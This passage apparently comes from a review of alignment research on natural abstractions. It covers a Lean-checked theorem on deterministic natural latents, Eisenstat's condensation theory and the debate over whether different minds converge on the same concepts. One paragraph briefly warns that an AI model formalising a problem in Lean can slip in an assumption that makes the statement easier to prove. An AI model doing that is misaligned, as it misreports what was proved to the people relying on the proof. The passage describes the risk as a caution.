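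This matches the largest ratio that Gillen and Harwood reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* in January 2026. For two bits that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, they came close to proving that the ratio never exceeds about 1.82. They had not shown that the best random latent they found, which involves a root of a sixth-degree polynomial, was the best overall and not just better than similar latents. Tens of hours of automated searches over bits with unequal probabilities, and over variables with three values, found no higher ratio.

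They had no good way to extend this to larger variables. They hoped to show that a stochastic latent could never have much less error than the better of the constant and the copy. A reader explained why this can't work in general. Take two strings of 2k bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent with no error, but the constant and the copy each have an error of k bits. For larger variables, the comparison must include some other deterministic latent, and nobody could say in general which one. Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

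### The computer-checked proof

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell posted a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) ],

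where C = 1771. The constant is the same however many values the observables have. In one respect this is stronger than the original conjecture, because a single Γ works against every Λ.

Lorell had spent about a month experimenting with using the latest language models to translate the problem into Lean and prove it there. Language models had played only a small part before, when one helped Wentworth and Lorell prove a minor result about redundancy in October 2025 while they were trying to repair the old proof. Someone else had spent around two weeks in 2026 trying to get Anthropic's Claude Fable to prove the same theorem. The model produced a proof with a large constant, but when asked to translate it into Lean, it found and fixed flaws dozens of times, until the person gave up.

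*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, 2026) explains that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author thinks it means. A model can add an assumption that makes the statement easier to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, therefore advises testing AI-generated code before trusting it. In this case, a reader had written the conjecture in Lean by hand before Lorell's post appeared, and the new proof also worked for that version with a little connecting code. The reader also ran the proof through a stricter checker designed to resist cheating.

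A reader soon reported that Claude Fable had reduced the constant to 698, and a later contribution reached 96. Lorell's experiments had suggested that the best possible constant was about 1.838, but another contributor found that it is at least 1.948, so it lies between 1.948 and 96.

These numbers make a great difference to what the theorem can tell anyone. Two bits always have a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.5 bits or less, because the constant or the copy will do. The theorem improves on this only when the stochastic errors are small enough:

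| Constant | Total stochastic error below which the theorem says something new about two bits |
|---|---|
| 1771 | 0.0003 bits |
| 698 | 0.0007 bits |
| 96 | 0.005 bits |
| 1.948, if it proves to be the true value | 0.26 bits |

For larger observables the threshold can be higher, but a constant of 96 is still too big for most practical purposes. Lorell hopes to reduce it to between 2 and 5.

Another reader, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a Lean proof for any number of observables. It covers latents recoverable from any one observable, latents that require all but one, and every case in between. Its constant depends on the number of observables.

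### Why the theorem bounds a sum

The theorem limits the total of the three errors. One reader wanted a stronger result, that some deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has redundancy errors only a constant factor larger. That result is false, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 supplied a counterexample in the discussion of the proof, using the same kind of noisy copy as before.

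Take X and Y with q = 0.11 again. This time the latent reveals X one time in a hundred, at random, and shows a blank otherwise. Its errors are

- mediation: 0.99 · 0.500 = 0.495 bits
- redundancy given Y: 0.01 · 0.500 = 0.005 bits
- redundancy given X: 0 bits.

A deterministic latent that mediates at least as well needs a mediation error of 0.495 bits or less. The constant just misses, at 0.500. Every other deterministic latent must give different values to at least two of the four combinations of X and Y. Picture the combinations as a two-by-two table:

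| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.445 | 0.055 |
| **X = 1** | 0.055 | 0.445 |

If the latent is not the same in all four cells, its value must change at least twice on a circuit around them. Each change happens within a row or a column, where someone who knows only X or only Y can't tell which of the two cells they are in. Each change therefore adds 0.25 bits, and the redundancy errors total at least 0.50 bits. The random latent's errors total 0.005 bits, a hundredth of that. If it revealed X one time in a thousand, the ratio would be a thousand, so no constant is large enough to bound the ratio in general.

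A random latent can follow one rule 1% of the time and another 99% of the time, and its errors are then a weighted average of the two rules' errors. A deterministic latent must follow a single rule. The theorem's sum doesn't reflect this difference, and here it is about 0.50 bits for the random latent, the constant and the copy.

The counterexample is also narrow. If the permitted mediation error rises from 0.495 to 0.501 bits, the constant latent qualifies with no redundancy error. A version that lets the mediation error grow by some constant factor may still be true, and the reader who had asked for the stronger result went on to look for one. For translation between agents, the bound based on the sum of the errors is probably good enough. If all three stochastic errors are at most ε, each deterministic error is at most 3Cε, which would be a useful guarantee if C were small.

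### A proof without an explanation

Lorell did not write out the proof in prose, considering it too ugly to show anyone, and admitted to not having gone through its details very carefully. Whether this matters depends on what the proof is for. Writing about proofs of software correctness in *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) argues that once a statement is right, in theory only the existence of its proof matters. For example, an engineer who wants to know that a program never crashes has little reason to read the proof.

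The theorem matters to the agenda partly because it justifies working with the cleaner definition, as Wentworth and Lorell wanted, although doing so loses a lot of precision until the constant is reduced. It also clarifies how the two kinds of latent are related. By the translation theorem, any latent that mediates well approximately determines Γ, so a good stochastic natural latent contains the deterministic one, much as the exact temperature contains "cold or warm".

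But people also read proofs to find out why something is true, and the failed proof offered an explanation, which was that optimal latents fall into blocks even when the distribution doesn't. This was wrong, or at least unsupported, and its appeal may have made the numerical warnings easier to dismiss. The Lean proof is valid but explains little about why the result holds. When a reader asked whether the problem was so hard because some theory was missing or because the conjecture was unnatural, Lorell had no idea. Lorell expects a proof with a nearly optimal constant to explain more, since an argument that loses a factor of several hundred probably includes steps unrelated to the real reason.

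The missing explanation also matters in practice, because the theorem guarantees that Γ exists but gives no efficient way to find it. The four combinations of two bits can be grouped in only 15 ways, few enough to check them all, but two observables with ten values each have 100 combinations, which can be grouped in about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways. Lorell would like a constructive proof, one that builds Γ from the observables. Without it, a researcher who finds a stochastic natural latent in real data still has to search for the deterministic one by other means.

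## Condensation: a theory of many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable that accounts for everything a set of observables has in common. But people's models of the world contain many concepts, most of which apply to only part of what a person sees. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from a 2025 paper, covers how to divide a whole model into latents, each attached to the observables it helps to explain. It also gives conditions under which two agents who divide their models well must end up with matching latents.

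Eisenstat (2026), in *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, starts by observing that humans can learn language from each other, and that different neural networks learn representations that correspond, at least partly, to one another and to human concepts. These are so far only empirical findings, and Eisenstat wants a theorem that explains which properties of the world and of our representations produce them.

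### Notebooks and questions

Abram Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), compares a model to an information desk. A clerk answers questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only thing to minimize is the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

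Material that several subjects share is best kept in its own notebook. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so a good library has a notebook on differential equations tagged with both subjects. If each subject's notebook had its own copy, the clerk would have to fetch the same text twice for a visitor who asked about both. Ordinary compression doesn't favour this kind of organisation. The shortest encoding of a whole library may be unreadable until someone decompresses all of it, even to answer one question.

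In the mathematical version, the questions are observables X1, …, Xn, and the notebooks are latents. Each non-empty set S of observables has one latent, Λ_S, which contributes to exactly the observables in S. Most of these latents can be constants, which contain no information. The latents that contribute to an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it.

The conditioned score of a set of observables A is the cost of answering questions about all of A:

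score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | every Λ_T whose set T strictly contains S).

The sum runs over every S that shares at least one observable with A. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a narrow notebook always fetches the broader ones above it, so the narrow one does not need to repeat what they contain.

The score can never be lower than H(X_A), the joint entropy of the observables in A, since the latents must contain enough information to reconstruct them. The excess has two parts:

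score(A) − H(X_A) = D + H(latents contributing to A | X_A).

D is a KL divergence that measures how much the latents depend on one another in ways the hierarchy leaves out. The other term is the information in the latents that the observables in A do not reveal.

A small example from *elementary condensation*, a 2026 post, shows how the score works. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words then follow independently, each either "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and either "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Any one word has an entropy of 2 bits, and any two have a joint entropy of 3 bits because they share the topic. If each word has its own latent and nothing is shared, a question about two words takes 4 bits, because both latents contain the topic. If the topic is instead a latent attached to all three words, the same question takes 3 bits.

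Suppose instead that the topic is attached only to the second and third words. The first word's latent then needs its own copy of the topic, and a question about the first two words again requires 4 bits. The topic latent contains the right information but is attached to the wrong set of words. In condensation, a concept therefore includes both the information in a latent and the set of observables that the latent contributes to.

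### Four clusters in two groups

A larger example has 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, which come in two groups, and clusters in the same group lie fairly close together. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals.

The sizes of the scores are easier to see if we replace the plane with a map and leave out the shape for now. Each group lies in one of 256 regions (8 bits), each cluster in one of the 64 districts of its group's region (6 bits), and each point at one of 16 spots in its cluster's district (4 bits). All the choices are random and independent. Points 1 to 9 belong to the first cluster, points 10 to 18 to the second, and so on.

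There are at least four ways to model these points:

- **Separate points.** Each point's full address is a latent of its own.
- **One vector.** Many neural networks that generate images turn a single random vector into the whole output. The vector is one latent attached to all 36 points.
- **Autoregressive.** The model produces the points in order, each from all the earlier ones. Whatever is new at one point can affect every later point, so its latent is attached to all of them.
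- **Hierarchy.** Each region is attached to the 18 points of its group, each district to the nine points of its cluster, and each spot to one point.

| Question | Joint entropy | Separate points | One vector | Autoregressive | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 18 bits | 18 | 184 | 18 | 18 |
| Point 36 | 18 bits | 18 | 184 | 184 | 18 |
| Points 28–36 (one cluster) | 50 bits | 162 | 184 | 184 | 50 |
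| All 36 points | 184 bits | 648 | 184 | 184 | 184 |

The single vector and the autoregressive model compress the whole dataset perfectly, but answering a question about the last point requires retrieving everything. Storing the points separately is ideal for questions about one point but very wasteful for all other questions. Only the hierarchy has the lowest possible score for every question.

Adding the shape back makes the hierarchy slightly imperfect. The shape is common to all 36 points and has 1.58 bits of entropy, but one point reveals little about it, so answering a question about one point can take up to 1.58 bits more than it should. The clusters' centres cause the same problem on a real plane, because a single point shows only roughly where its cluster's centre is. Condensation works well when a few observables are enough to determine each latent.

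### What two good condensations share

A condensation is perfect if the score equals the joint entropy for every set of observables. Both parts of the excess must then be zero, which gives two conditions:

- Any single observable determines every latent that contributes to it.
- The hierarchy explains all the dependence among the latents. For example, the latents that contribute to X1 and those that contribute to X2 are independent, given the ones that contribute to both.

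The map meets both conditions. A point's address gives its region, district and spot, and two points in different clusters of the same group share only the region.

Eisenstat uses "concept" to mean a latent together with all the broader latents above it. If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables, then for every set S, their concepts at S determine each other.

The proof applies the translation theorem for natural latents repeatedly. For example, X1 alone determines Alice's concept for the set {X1, X2, X3}. Bob's latents that contribute to X1 determine X1, so they determine her concept too. The same is true of his latents that contribute to X2. These two collections are independent given the latents they share, so anything both determine must be a function of the shared latents. Alice's concept is therefore a function of Bob's latents that contribute to both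 X1 and X2. Repeating the argument with X3 leaves only the latents that contribute to all three, which make up Bob's concept for that set. Swapping Alice and Bob shows that Bob's concept is also a function of Alice's.

The theorem matches whole concepts because single latents need not match. Alice might record a district by its number within the region, while Bob records its full address, including the region. The repetition doesn't worsen Bob's score, since the score counts only what is new given the broader latents. Alice's region and district number together determine Bob's address, but the district number alone does not.

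When scores are imperfect, information can leak from one concept into its neighbours. Eisenstat's general theorem allows for this by bounding how uncertain Alice's concept remains given a somewhat larger collection of Bob's latents. The bound adds up the errors from the observables failing to reveal Alice's latents and from the dependence remaining among Bob's. It can grow with each step of the argument, so it is most informative for models that need only a few steps.

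In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a relaxed standard, "almost perfect condensation", for cases in which a single observable gives too little information about a latent. For example, each observation might be the sum of one roll from each of two dice, chosen from several biased dice. One sum gives very little information about either die, but many sums determine the biases closely. Under the relaxed standard, a latent only has to be recoverable from more than some number k of the observables it contributes to. A low conditioned score implies this condition and the approximate independence that goes with it, but the reverse holds only under a stronger version of recoverability.

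The match between two such models depends on how distinct each model's latents are. If the sets attached to different latents always differ by more than k observables in both models, the latents should match one to one. If this is true of only one model, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If it is true of neither, each latent should be determined by a small number of the other model's latents. Eisenstat outlined these results but did not write out full proofs.

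### How it relates to natural latents

Any natural latent Λ gives a simple condensation. Attach Λ to all the observables, give each observable X_i a latent of its own that is just a copy of it, and leave everything else empty. The excess score for a set A is then

[Σ H(X_i | Λ) − H(X_A | Λ)] + H(Λ | X_A),

where the sum runs over the observables in A. The part in brackets is the mediation error among those observables, and the last term is at most the redundancy error. If each error is at most ε, the excess is at most 2ε.

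In the other direction, a condensation gives many natural latents, though most are weak. A weak natural latent makes the observables independent, like any natural latent, but it only has to be recoverable when any one observable is left out. One example is the collection of all latents that contribute to more than one observable. Given this collection, each observable depends only on its private latent, so the observables are independent. The collection can still be recovered without any one observable, because every latent in it also contributes to another.

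On the map, the collection consists of both regions and all four districts, 40 bits in total. Any 35 of the points reveal all of it, but one point reveals only its own region and district, which is 14 bits. The collection is therefore a weak natural latent over the 36 points, but far from an ordinary one.

A set of observables has an ordinary natural latent when no subset shares more structure than the whole set does. The nine points of one cluster are such a set, and their natural latent is their region and district together. The 18 points of a group are not such a set, because two points in the same cluster share a district as well as a region. But the region becomes a natural latent if we treat each cluster as one large observable. Someone looking for natural latents has to find the right groupings one at a time, whereas a good condensation contains all of them at once.

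Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other is a special case of the agreement theorem. We can turn both latents into condensations as above. No set is larger than the set of all observables, so the concept at the top of each model is just the natural latent. The agreement theorem then implies that each latent determines the other.

### What the theory leaves open

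Some distributions have no good condensation. One example is a staircase light with a switch at each end, where the lamp is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. If both switches are set at random, the switches and the lamp have a joint entropy of 2 bits, because any two of them determine the third. But any two are also independent, so a latent that could be read from either one would contain no information. Without a shared latent, a question about all three takes 3 bits, one more than their joint entropy. With a shared latent that records both switches, a question about the lamp alone takes 2 bits when it should take 1. *Condensation* traces the general problem to structure of this kind, which appears only when a third variable is added to a pair.

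Concepts of similar size are another difficulty. The rough shape of a tree is easy to separate from the shape of a twig, because an observer can work out the tree's shape without looking at the twig. It is harder to separate from the shape of a large branch, because an observer who ignores the branch will get the tree's shape wrong. The definition of almost perfect condensation uses the same number k for how many observables reveal a latent and for how much two latents' sets of observables must differ, so it works only where the scales are well separated. Many physical systems, including magnets near the temperature where they lose their magnetism, have structure at every scale.

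A random walk shows that good models of such systems may not match piece by piece. Suppose that someone takes 1,000 steps, each forwards or backwards at random. Alice models the walk by recording the position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and keeps halving the intervals. Bob starts with step 400, then records steps 200 and 700, and keeps dividing the intervals too. In both models, the stretches before and after a recorded step are independent given the position at that step. Bob's model has to reproduce the whole walk, so it must also contain the position at step 500, but that position may appear only as a detail of some short interval. None of his broadest latents matches it, although a few of his fairly broad ones together give a good estimate. The two models therefore agree, but more weakly than if they had the same concepts.

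Like the work on natural latents, the theory ignores how much computation is needed. Demski also finds the retrieval rule artificial. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag. If the clerks could choose which notebooks to fetch, the most efficient library would have one compressed answer for each possible request and no shared concepts. A penalty for storage might bring the shared concepts back, but nobody has worked out that version.

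Condensation also has a version for particular data, such as a single image, rather than random variables. It replaces the latents with pieces of a computer program and entropy with the length of those pieces. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* (2026) applies a simple form of it to an image of two red squares on a black background. The ideal program has one string for the concept of a red square, one for each particular square, one for the background and a top string that combines the others. This form fails on a long random string of bits in which 70% are ones. Each bit carries only 0.88 bits of information on average, but no string in the program can be shorter than 1 bit, so knowing about the 70% saves nothing. Eisenstat proposes that the top string assign probabilities to the others. A one would then take 0.51 bits and a zero 1.74, for an average of 0.88.

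The theory also does not provide a method for finding a good condensation. With 36 observables, a latent could be attached to any of about 69 billion sets of them. *elementary condensation* reports scores for features taken from small language models, and the scores ranked different feature-extraction methods fairly sensibly. The post did not test the agreement theorem. Such a test would require two separately built representations that both score well.

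The same experiments show how much depends on the choice of observables. When the observables were the positions in random 12-token windows of web text (tokens are words or pieces of words), no method found shared concepts that saved more than about a tenth of a bit. Web text is full of shared concepts, but they have no fixed relation to particular positions in a random window. Eisenstat prefers to call the observables "given variables", partly because dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on it. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants a theory of what agents have in common that doesn't assume a universally correct way to describe the world. The present mathematics doesn't reflect that preference, because two perfect condensations of the same given variables cannot disagree about the concepts.

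## The case that abstractions depend on the agent

The translation theorem and Eisenstat's agreement theorem both start with two agents who have the same observables and make the same predictions. Critics of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis think this assumes too much, and that sufficiently different minds would divide up the same world in different ways. In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood argues that when two systems converge on the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar.

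### Four ways of being alike

Harwood describes pairs of systems that do not share an abstraction and asks whether a believer in the hypothesis would think each pair refutes it. In the first, two systems with the same goals watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera, and only the first forms a concept of blue. A believer would attribute the difference to the cameras, so the hypothesis must require similar senses. Someone on North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid contact with outsiders, probably has no concept of a laptop because they have never come across one, so the hypothesis must require similar environments too.

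The third condition is similar constraints, which Harwood illustrates with a small video game. The board has six rows of six pixels, each black or white at random. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps, it scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, an agent can play perfectly without any abstraction, using a list of separate instructions for all 36 pixels. If training penalises long programs, the agent will probably learn an abstraction that works equally well, with one rule for "top half" and another for "bottom half".

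For the last condition, Harwood keeps the senses, the board and the memory limit the same and changes only the goal. System A scores points as before. System B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the middle four-by-four square. A should learn "top half" and "bottom half", while B should learn "outer rim" and "middle square". Counting the pixels shows how unrelated these concepts are:

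| | Outer rim | Middle square |
|---|---|---|
| **Top half** | 10 pixels | 8 pixels |
| **Bottom half** | 10 pixels | 8 pixels |

Knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help you predict whether it is on the rim. The mutual information between the two is zero, so neither system's concept translates into the other's.

Harwood also gives examples from nature, such as the dance honeybees use to tell other bees about flowers some 40 metres away. Bees presumably have a concept to go with the dance. Researchers who specifically wanted to understand bees took years to learn what it means. If the hypothesis is only that one mind can learn another's concepts by setting out to study them, Harwood would like people to stop saying that minds "naturally converge".

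Believers in the hypothesis can add all four conditions, but then it comes close to what Harwood calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that systems have the same abstractions if they are the same in every respect. Or they can leave the conditions out and name an abstraction that systems would share even if they differed in all four. Harwood suspects that for any abstraction they named, someone could design a system that lacked it.

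Harwood suggests some ways forward. One is an idea Alex Altair raised in the conversation that prompted the post, that small changes to an agent's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, so only enormously different goals would produce very different concepts. Another is to keep the claim that the world has an objective set of abstractions but drop the claim that most minds find it. For example, general relativity may be the correct theory of gravity even though plenty of intelligent agents will never learn it or need it. Restoring the stronger claim would then require proving that agents can't achieve their goals without the objective set.

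### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth accepts only one of Harwood's four conditions, the shared environment. He thinks agents with different senses can still converge, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. For example, humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another reader mentioned Tadoma, a method deafblind people use to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face.

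Wentworth also rejects the conditions about constraints and goals. He writes that a lack of convergence across different goals would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. He adds his own condition that the goals and the environment must reward fairly general-purpose abilities and the agent must actually acquire them. A weaker or narrower agent will typically use some subset of the natural abstractions, so bees and mice can lack most human concepts without refuting the hypothesis. If two weak agents have similar senses or goals, their subsets will tend to overlap more. He doesn't expect a continuum of concepts that blend into one another, even among weak agents.

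In this account, agents don't have to use natural abstractions, but doing so saves computation. An agent could instead simulate every particle, which would take an exponentially large amount of computation, or use a bad abstraction and make wrong predictions. According to Wentworth, reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient uses the natural abstractions. Harwood said this explanation cleared up a lot.

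The reply avoids triviality, because agents can share an environment and be generally capable while still being far from identical. But it needs some reason to think that general ability makes goals matter less. Wentworth has compared the situation to a game whose players learn the winning condition only near the end. Until then, they all benefit from gathering resources, collecting information and building versatile tools, so they have to keep track of many of the same things. Another reader of Harwood's post similarly suggested that a few levers control a great deal in the long run, and that agents with long-term goals will all want to control them.

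A reader of Wentworth and Lorell thought that their definitions left out this practical side of abstractions. Pressing on one tooth turns a whole gear, and the gear's rotation is both the redundant information and what a person can usefully control. The word "stop" is useful because other people understand it and respond, which has little to do with the fact that many different sounds count as the same word.

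### Does the pixel game refute the reply?

The pixel game appears at first to be the failure that Wentworth said would refute his claim. The two systems share an environment and differ only in their goals, yet they end up with unrelated concepts.

It doesn't refute him, for two reasons. First, the game doesn't reward general ability, since a perfect player only has to go through 36 squares and apply a fixed rule. Second, the board contains almost nothing to abstract. The starting colours are independent of one another, and no pixel affects any other. If we apply Wentworth's resampling procedure to the starting board, redrawing every pixel once erases all 36 bits. The Redundant Information Hypothesis therefore implies that the board has no natural abstractions that group pixels together. As a reader pointed out, the groups come from the scoring rules. The board does supply its layout, which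 both systems probably represent in the same way. For example, "top half" means rows 1 to 3, and "outer rim" means row or column 1 or 6.

The game shows that an agent's goals determine its concepts when the world's structure doesn't favour any particular ones. This still limits the hypothesis, because parts of the actual world are like the board. For instance, nothing about the buttons in a mixed drawer determines whether to sort them first by colour or by size, so even very capable agents might group them differently if they wanted them for different purposes.

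The same reader proposed a version with both systems on one board. The systems disagree about 18 of the 36 pixels: the ten rim pixels in the top half and the eight middle-square pixels in the bottom half. To predict which of its pixels B will flip back, A has to learn B's regions, even though they play no part in A's goal. This seems a good counterexample to Harwood's claim that systems need similar goals to have similar abstractions. It also means that which abstractions are natural depends partly on which other agents are around.

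The bee dance works the same way for anyone who has to predict bees. The dance is unique to bees, but it communicates the location of food, and humans had both concepts long before they studied it. The reader compared this with units of length. Different cultures have used metres, yards and cubits, so none of those units is a natural abstraction, but distance probably is.

### Pressure and the limits of the senses

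In a conversation about the gas in a box, another researcher asked Wentworth whether pressure would still be a useful abstraction for someone who cared only about the position of one particular molecule. Wentworth said that it would. Chaos makes the other details of an earlier measurement useless, so pressure, temperature and volume still summarise everything the measurement reveals about where the molecule will be later. (If someone cares only about the tenth digit of its position, no earlier measurement helps at all, and they need no abstractions.)

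The researcher objected that knowing the pressure doesn't help locate a given molecule, so a person with this goal has no reason to track the pressure. Wentworth replied that agents can't freely choose which distinctions they track, because the limited precision of their observations determines the fullest useful summary and they can only choose to discard more. The researcher answered that the summary then depends on the senses that produced the observations, so an agent with other senses might have a different summary, and Wentworth agreed.

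This concession is important because it makes natural abstractions relative to an observer, at least in principle. How much that matters in practice depends on how far capable agents extend their senses. Humans cannot see heat but have built thermal cameras, and two species with very different senses might eventually build instruments that measure much the same things. The researcher found this reasonable but wanted to know how much the two species' abstractions would overlap, and neither of them had a numerical estimate.

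### The choice of coarse-graining

An essay from February 2026 argues that even the gas, the agenda's best example, needs an observer to make choices. Boltzmann's formula for the entropy of a gas is

S = k ln W,

where W is the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with a large-scale description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so before counting anything a physicist has to divide the possibilities into cells. This is called coarse-graining, and classical mechanics doesn't dictate the cells. A different definition of entropy, due to the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, needs no cells, but it stays constant as the molecules move. Only the coarse-grained version increases. The conclusion is that the supposedly natural variables of thermodynamics depend partly on human decisions.

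The size of the cells matters very little. Halving the cell size for each of N molecules multiplies W by 2^N and raises the entropy by N·k·ln 2. The increase is the same for every state of the gas, so the entropy differences between states, which are used to predict heat and work, do not change. The total energy does not depend on the cells either.

The choice of which differences to record matters more. Suppose a partition divides a box in half, with neon-20 on one side and the same amount of neon-22 on the other, and someone removes the partition. An observer who cannot distinguish the isotopes sees nothing happen. An observer who can distinguish them sees two gases mix and calculates an entropy increase of N·k·ln 2, where N is the total number of atoms. Neither has made a mistake, so entropy depends on the observer here, much as the concept of blue depends on the camera. But the second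 observer has the same concepts as the first, except for recording a separate number of atoms for each isotope. This fits Wentworth's prediction that the less discerning observer will use a subset of the other's abstractions.

The essay also points out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the radiation inside a hot oven also has a temperature, and it contains no molecules. This makes it harder to say what temperature is a latent of, if it is a natural latent. The definition of redundancy can probably handle this case, because the latent can be a different function of each observable. Someone could work out the oven's temperature from either the air or the radiation, using a different calculation for each. Once they know the temperature, the details of one tell them almost nothing about the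 details of the other.

Differences of scale are harder to deal with. Physics uses different theories at different scales, and they don't always fit together smoothly. Ray theory, for example, predicts that light is infinitely bright wherever rays bunch together, as in the curved line of light inside a cup. Wave theory predicts a finite brightness and a pattern of fine fringes, which small corrections to ray theory can't produce. Agents that lived at very different scales might therefore develop concepts that don't fit together. The theorems on translation don't help here, because they assume that the agents share their observables. But human physicists use both theories of light and know when to switch between them, so a capable mind can apparently collect concepts from several scales without a single theory that covers them all.

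### Too many abstractions, or too few

In *Take 4* (2022), Charlie Steiner objects that even if natural abstractions exist, there may be too many of them. People have several ways of talking about one another, each with its own concepts, and more than one of these concepts is called "human values". If any of them is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they might even form a continuum. The world would then greatly narrow the possible meanings, but people would still have to choose carefully among many similar ones.

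*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. Efficient learning algorithms favour some concepts more strongly than others, so AI systems should learn the most natural candidate in each cluster. For human values, the post suggests a minimal model of what the acceptable versions have in common. A commenter objected that this seems to concede that a system would learn something other than the values people want it to have. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are discrete. If naturalness varies smoothly, two learners with slightly different biases could settle on slightly different concepts. The reply works best if some concepts are much more natural than similar ones, which nobody has shown for concepts like values.

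Steiner's second worry, in *Take 5* (2022), is that systems will learn too few abstractions because they are "lazy". Once a neural network has learned one way to solve a problem, training does little to make it learn another. Suppose a network is learning to tell cows from camels, and every cow in its training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. It can get every answer right from the ground alone. In a standard classifier, the strength of the correction from each picture is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the truth. That gap is 0.5 when the network gives the right answer a probability of 50%, and 0.001 when it gives it 99.9%. Once the network has reached 99.9% by using the ground, the pressure to learn the shape of a cow is 500 times weaker. Which adequate solution a network learns first may depend on its random starting values.

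For this reason, Steiner distinguishes useful abstractions from vital ones, without which a system cannot do a task at all. Training reliably produces the vital ones, and a system that lacks them can be identified by its poor score. But Steiner expects the vital ones to be basic concepts such as "discrete object", not concepts as specific as "human values". More varied training would help with the cows, because pictures of cows on beaches would make the ground an unreliable sign of a cow, but it would not help where two concepts work equally well in every situation the system meets.

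### Numbers and natural kinds

One reader told Harwood that the idea of there being no natural abstractions was "deeply silly", and offered the counting numbers as a counterexample. But numbers are an awkward example for the agenda too. In the earlier puzzle about the rug, the sweater and the bottle of water, you can't tell from any single object on the floor that there are three.

A different choice of observables resolves part of the puzzle. Photographs of the floor from two opposite corners each show three objects, so the count is redundant between the pictures. It is also redundant over time, because rugs and sweaters stay separate from one day to the next. The number of molecules in the gas was one of the original examples of a natural abstraction for much the same reason.

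However, this explains only the number of things in a particular place. Three objects on a floor and three moons around a distant planet have a number in common, but learning about the floor gives no information about the moons, so there is no shared information for a latent to capture. "Three" seems to be a value that many different latents can take, not a latent itself. A separate proposal is that concepts of this sort recur. "Vector" and "market" appear in descriptions of many unrelated systems, while "tree on Earth" belongs in one place in a complete description of the world. Numbers fit that proposal well, but recurrence is not redundancy. The claim that all natural abstractions are functions of redundant information therefore either is false for numbers or has to be limited to concepts about particular parts of the world.

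Counting also requires a unit. The philosopher Gottlob Frege observed that someone handed a pile of playing cards and asked for "the number" needs to know whether to count cards or packs. The choice depends on what the person asking wants to know, which supports Harwood. But once two people agree on the unit, only one answer is right.

Philosophers have long debated natural kinds, which are categories that correspond to real structure in the world instead of human convention. Chemical elements are a standard example. The Universality Hypothesis is close to the view that natural kinds exist and that many human categories match them. However, it includes artefacts such as cars among natural abstractions, while philosophers disagree about whether artefacts can be natural kinds. It also predicts that many minds will use natural abstractions, whereas gold could be a natural kind even if nobody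 ever had a concept of it.

People choose their categories, but some choices are better than others. The population centre of the United States, an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is well defined but explains almost nothing, and it would be surprising if aliens studying the country came up with it independently. Pressure is a much better candidate for a natural abstraction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, has suggested a position between the two sides. Commenting on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he expected an AI's concepts to match human ones to some extent when they serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find that it had thoughts about electrons. He expected much larger differences in concepts that involve the AI's own workings. For example, the AI might have no concept of "easy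 to understand", because easiness is not in the environment. This fits most of the cases above, in which agents agree about temperature and distance but can differ about groupings that depend on their own purposes.

### What would separate the two sides

Harwood was frustrated that defenders agreed that many systems don't share abstractions but didn't count this as evidence against the hypothesis. Both sides expect bees and people to have different concepts, and nearly identical agents to have the same ones. To tell the two views apart, an experiment would need very capable agents with different goals, in a world with plenty of redundant structure.

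The gear from the earlier example could provide one. Imagine a simulated workshop full of gears and oil, in which each agent has to do a wide variety of tasks. Its reward depends on the gear's speed and temperature through the mixture

ω^α · T,

and α is different for each agent. If concepts follow goals, as Harwood argues, the quantity that each agent represents should change smoothly with α. If Wentworth is right, capable agents should all represent speed and temperature separately, whatever the value of α, and combine them only to work out the reward. Giving the agents different sensors would test the condition about senses in the same way.

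The experimenters would then repeat the test with more capable agents. Wentworth's view implies that the agents' concepts should overlap more as their abilities grow, even if their goals stay just as far apart. To make the test fair, the experimenters would have to measure general ability by performance on new tasks before looking at the agents' concepts. Otherwise a defender could explain away any failure to converge by saying the agents were not general enough.

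## How far the theorems support the claims

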